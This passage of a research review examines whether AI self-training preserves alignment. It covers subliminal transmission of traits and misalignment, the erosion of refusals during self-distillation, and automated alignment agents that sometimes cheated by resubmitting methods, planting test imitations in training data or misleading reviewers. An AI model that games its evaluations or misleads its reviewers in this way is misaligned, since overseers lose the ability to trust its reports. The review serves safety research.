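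For example, a user might ask why the Roman Empire was so successful and give the system access to the whole internet. The top copy is told only the question and that the internet is available. It passes subquestions down through several levels until each copy at the bottom looks up one small fact. The copies then pass short answers back up, and each copy combines only a few of them.

The proposal assumes that harmful inputs are usually complicated. If each message carries at most 20 bits, there are only about a million possible messages, so a developer could test a copy on all of them, which would be impossible with full pages of text. Christiano expected that dividing work this way might make the system both more capable and more secure.

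Dividing the input can cause problems, however. In Ought's film-review experiment, short quotations lost meaning that a reader of the whole review would have understood. Harmless pieces can also add up to something harmful. If the copies faithfully reconstruct an attacker's argument step by step, the team may act on its conclusion even though no copy read the whole argument. Yudkowsky's objection about parts and wholes applies here too, and dividing the input more finely could make this problem worse.

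### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the animal, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. They also found the effect when the data was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

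*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves. Each student trained on 10,000 outputs from a teacher with a preference, and a control student trained on outputs from a teacher without one. With Qwen2.5-7B, the student of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

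Reading the data would not have exposed the preference. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick the teacher's about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A more powerful classifier might do better.

The effect is far from universal. Ministral-8B showed almost none of it, and chess moves generally transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did. Qwen students trained on numbers generated by teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers were less likely than the control to name their teacher's favored animal.

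Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's instruction shifts the network's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns this shift from the text. Much of the direction is specific to one model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the network. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes from the literature that the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, although there is decent evidence of transfer between different base models.

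Useful skills can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had practised counting letters answered a set of general instructions, and a student trained on those answers got better at counting letters. A control student stayed at the original 26.6%.

The amplify-and-distil loop usually provides the conditions in which subliminal learning is strongest, because the student starts as a copy of the model inside the teacher. Selecting only correct answers would not necessarily remove an unwanted trait, since correct answers can carry it too. Subliminal learning could preserve a bad aim through many rounds, but only if the teacher already has it, so it doesn't explain how such an aim would arise.

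### Changes in conduct during self-training

Several experiments have found that a model can behave worse after self-training even when nobody gives it a bad example. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. All of them scored lower on standard safety tests after the training, and the two that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps declined gradually. Another model, trained to operate a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites before self-training but did neither afterward.

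One of their results bears directly on step 2 of the induction argument because it involved no training. They gave a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model a memory of strategies from its earlier work, which is a form of amplification. The amplified system behaved much worse than the underlying model, refusing 54.4% of requests to write harmful code instead of 99.4%.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, found a similar decline in three small models trained by two methods of self-improvement. The models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70% to 75% after 500 training steps, with most of the drop in the first 200. The researchers then identified the internal features that contributed most to refusals, fewer than 2% of the total, and penalised changes to them during training. They report that this preserved refusals better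 than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of ability.

Harmless feedback can have an even larger effect. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with models that refused or safely answered 20 harmful requests. They then used context distillation, with a short cue such as "Excellent" in the teacher's context. After every update, the new model became the teacher. The researchers then measured how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests:

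| Training with the cue "Excellent" | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26% | 31% |
| Harmful requests, teacher's answers | 94% | 97% |
| Selected harmless requests, teacher's answers | 70% | 83% |
| Selected harmless requests, student's answers | 70% | 53% |

Performance on mathematics and instruction-following did not decline, so a developer who tested only ability would have noticed nothing. Larger models in the Qwen3 family changed more. Praise from a simulated user who accepted the model's refusals also raised compliance, to as much as 64%. The cue "Do not help with my request" did not raise compliance.

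Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words, where much of a model's safety training takes effect, and that repeated training enlarges the change. In the simple model of drift above, c would then be greater than 1.

The figures show how bad the effect can get, not how bad it usually is. For each model, the researchers reported the stage of training with the highest scores for harmful compliance, after excluding stages at which the model wrote too much nonsense. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, so the researchers had to search for requests that did. The procedure also included no useful amplification. A model that stops refusing may have lost a habit that safety training had only weakly established, without acquiring a harmful aim.

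### AI-made training that improved conduct

In other experiments, Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment improved models' conduct by training them on data that a model produced by applying written principles. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training models to reason on harmless tasks made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, partly because they played down the harm in their written reasoning. A small amount of training in reasoning about safety largely solved the problem without reducing their reasoning ability.

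*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied methods that train a model to behave more consistently, without any labels for good conduct. These methods suppressed some faults that the researchers had deliberately induced, such as reward hacking, but strengthened sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. As with repeated voting on facts, training for consistency can reinforce a fault that the model already shows reliably.

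*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, provides the most extensive positive evidence. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small models. The agents could not use text from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods drew on the small model's own output. Nearly all the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

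The agents received a score based on how much of the remaining room for improvement a method used on each of several tests:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve results on even one test scored zero. The evaluators also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

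This study and the one by Abdel Sadek and colleagues both trained models on their own output, but got opposite results. The main difference is probably that Anthropic's agents measured conduct after every attempt and kept only what improved it. When they optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

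Another experiment resembles a single step of the induction argument. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of conduct. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some safety-related training, people had chosen the ten faults, and the same kind of audit both guided the search and supplied the final score. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, let alone another round.

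A monitoring system found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in some they put imitations of the tests in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the detected attempts became a reported method. Claude Opus 4.8 also confirmed the suspected cases, so the count may leave out forms of cheating that the model does not recognise.

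*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if no agent cheats. Much safety work involves judgements that are hard to check, and agents and people may overlook the same systematic error. Developers would then be confident in a successor that was not safe. Anthropic's agents worked on faults that people already knew how to measure, but the induction argument also requires overseers to catch faults that nobody has yet designed a test for.
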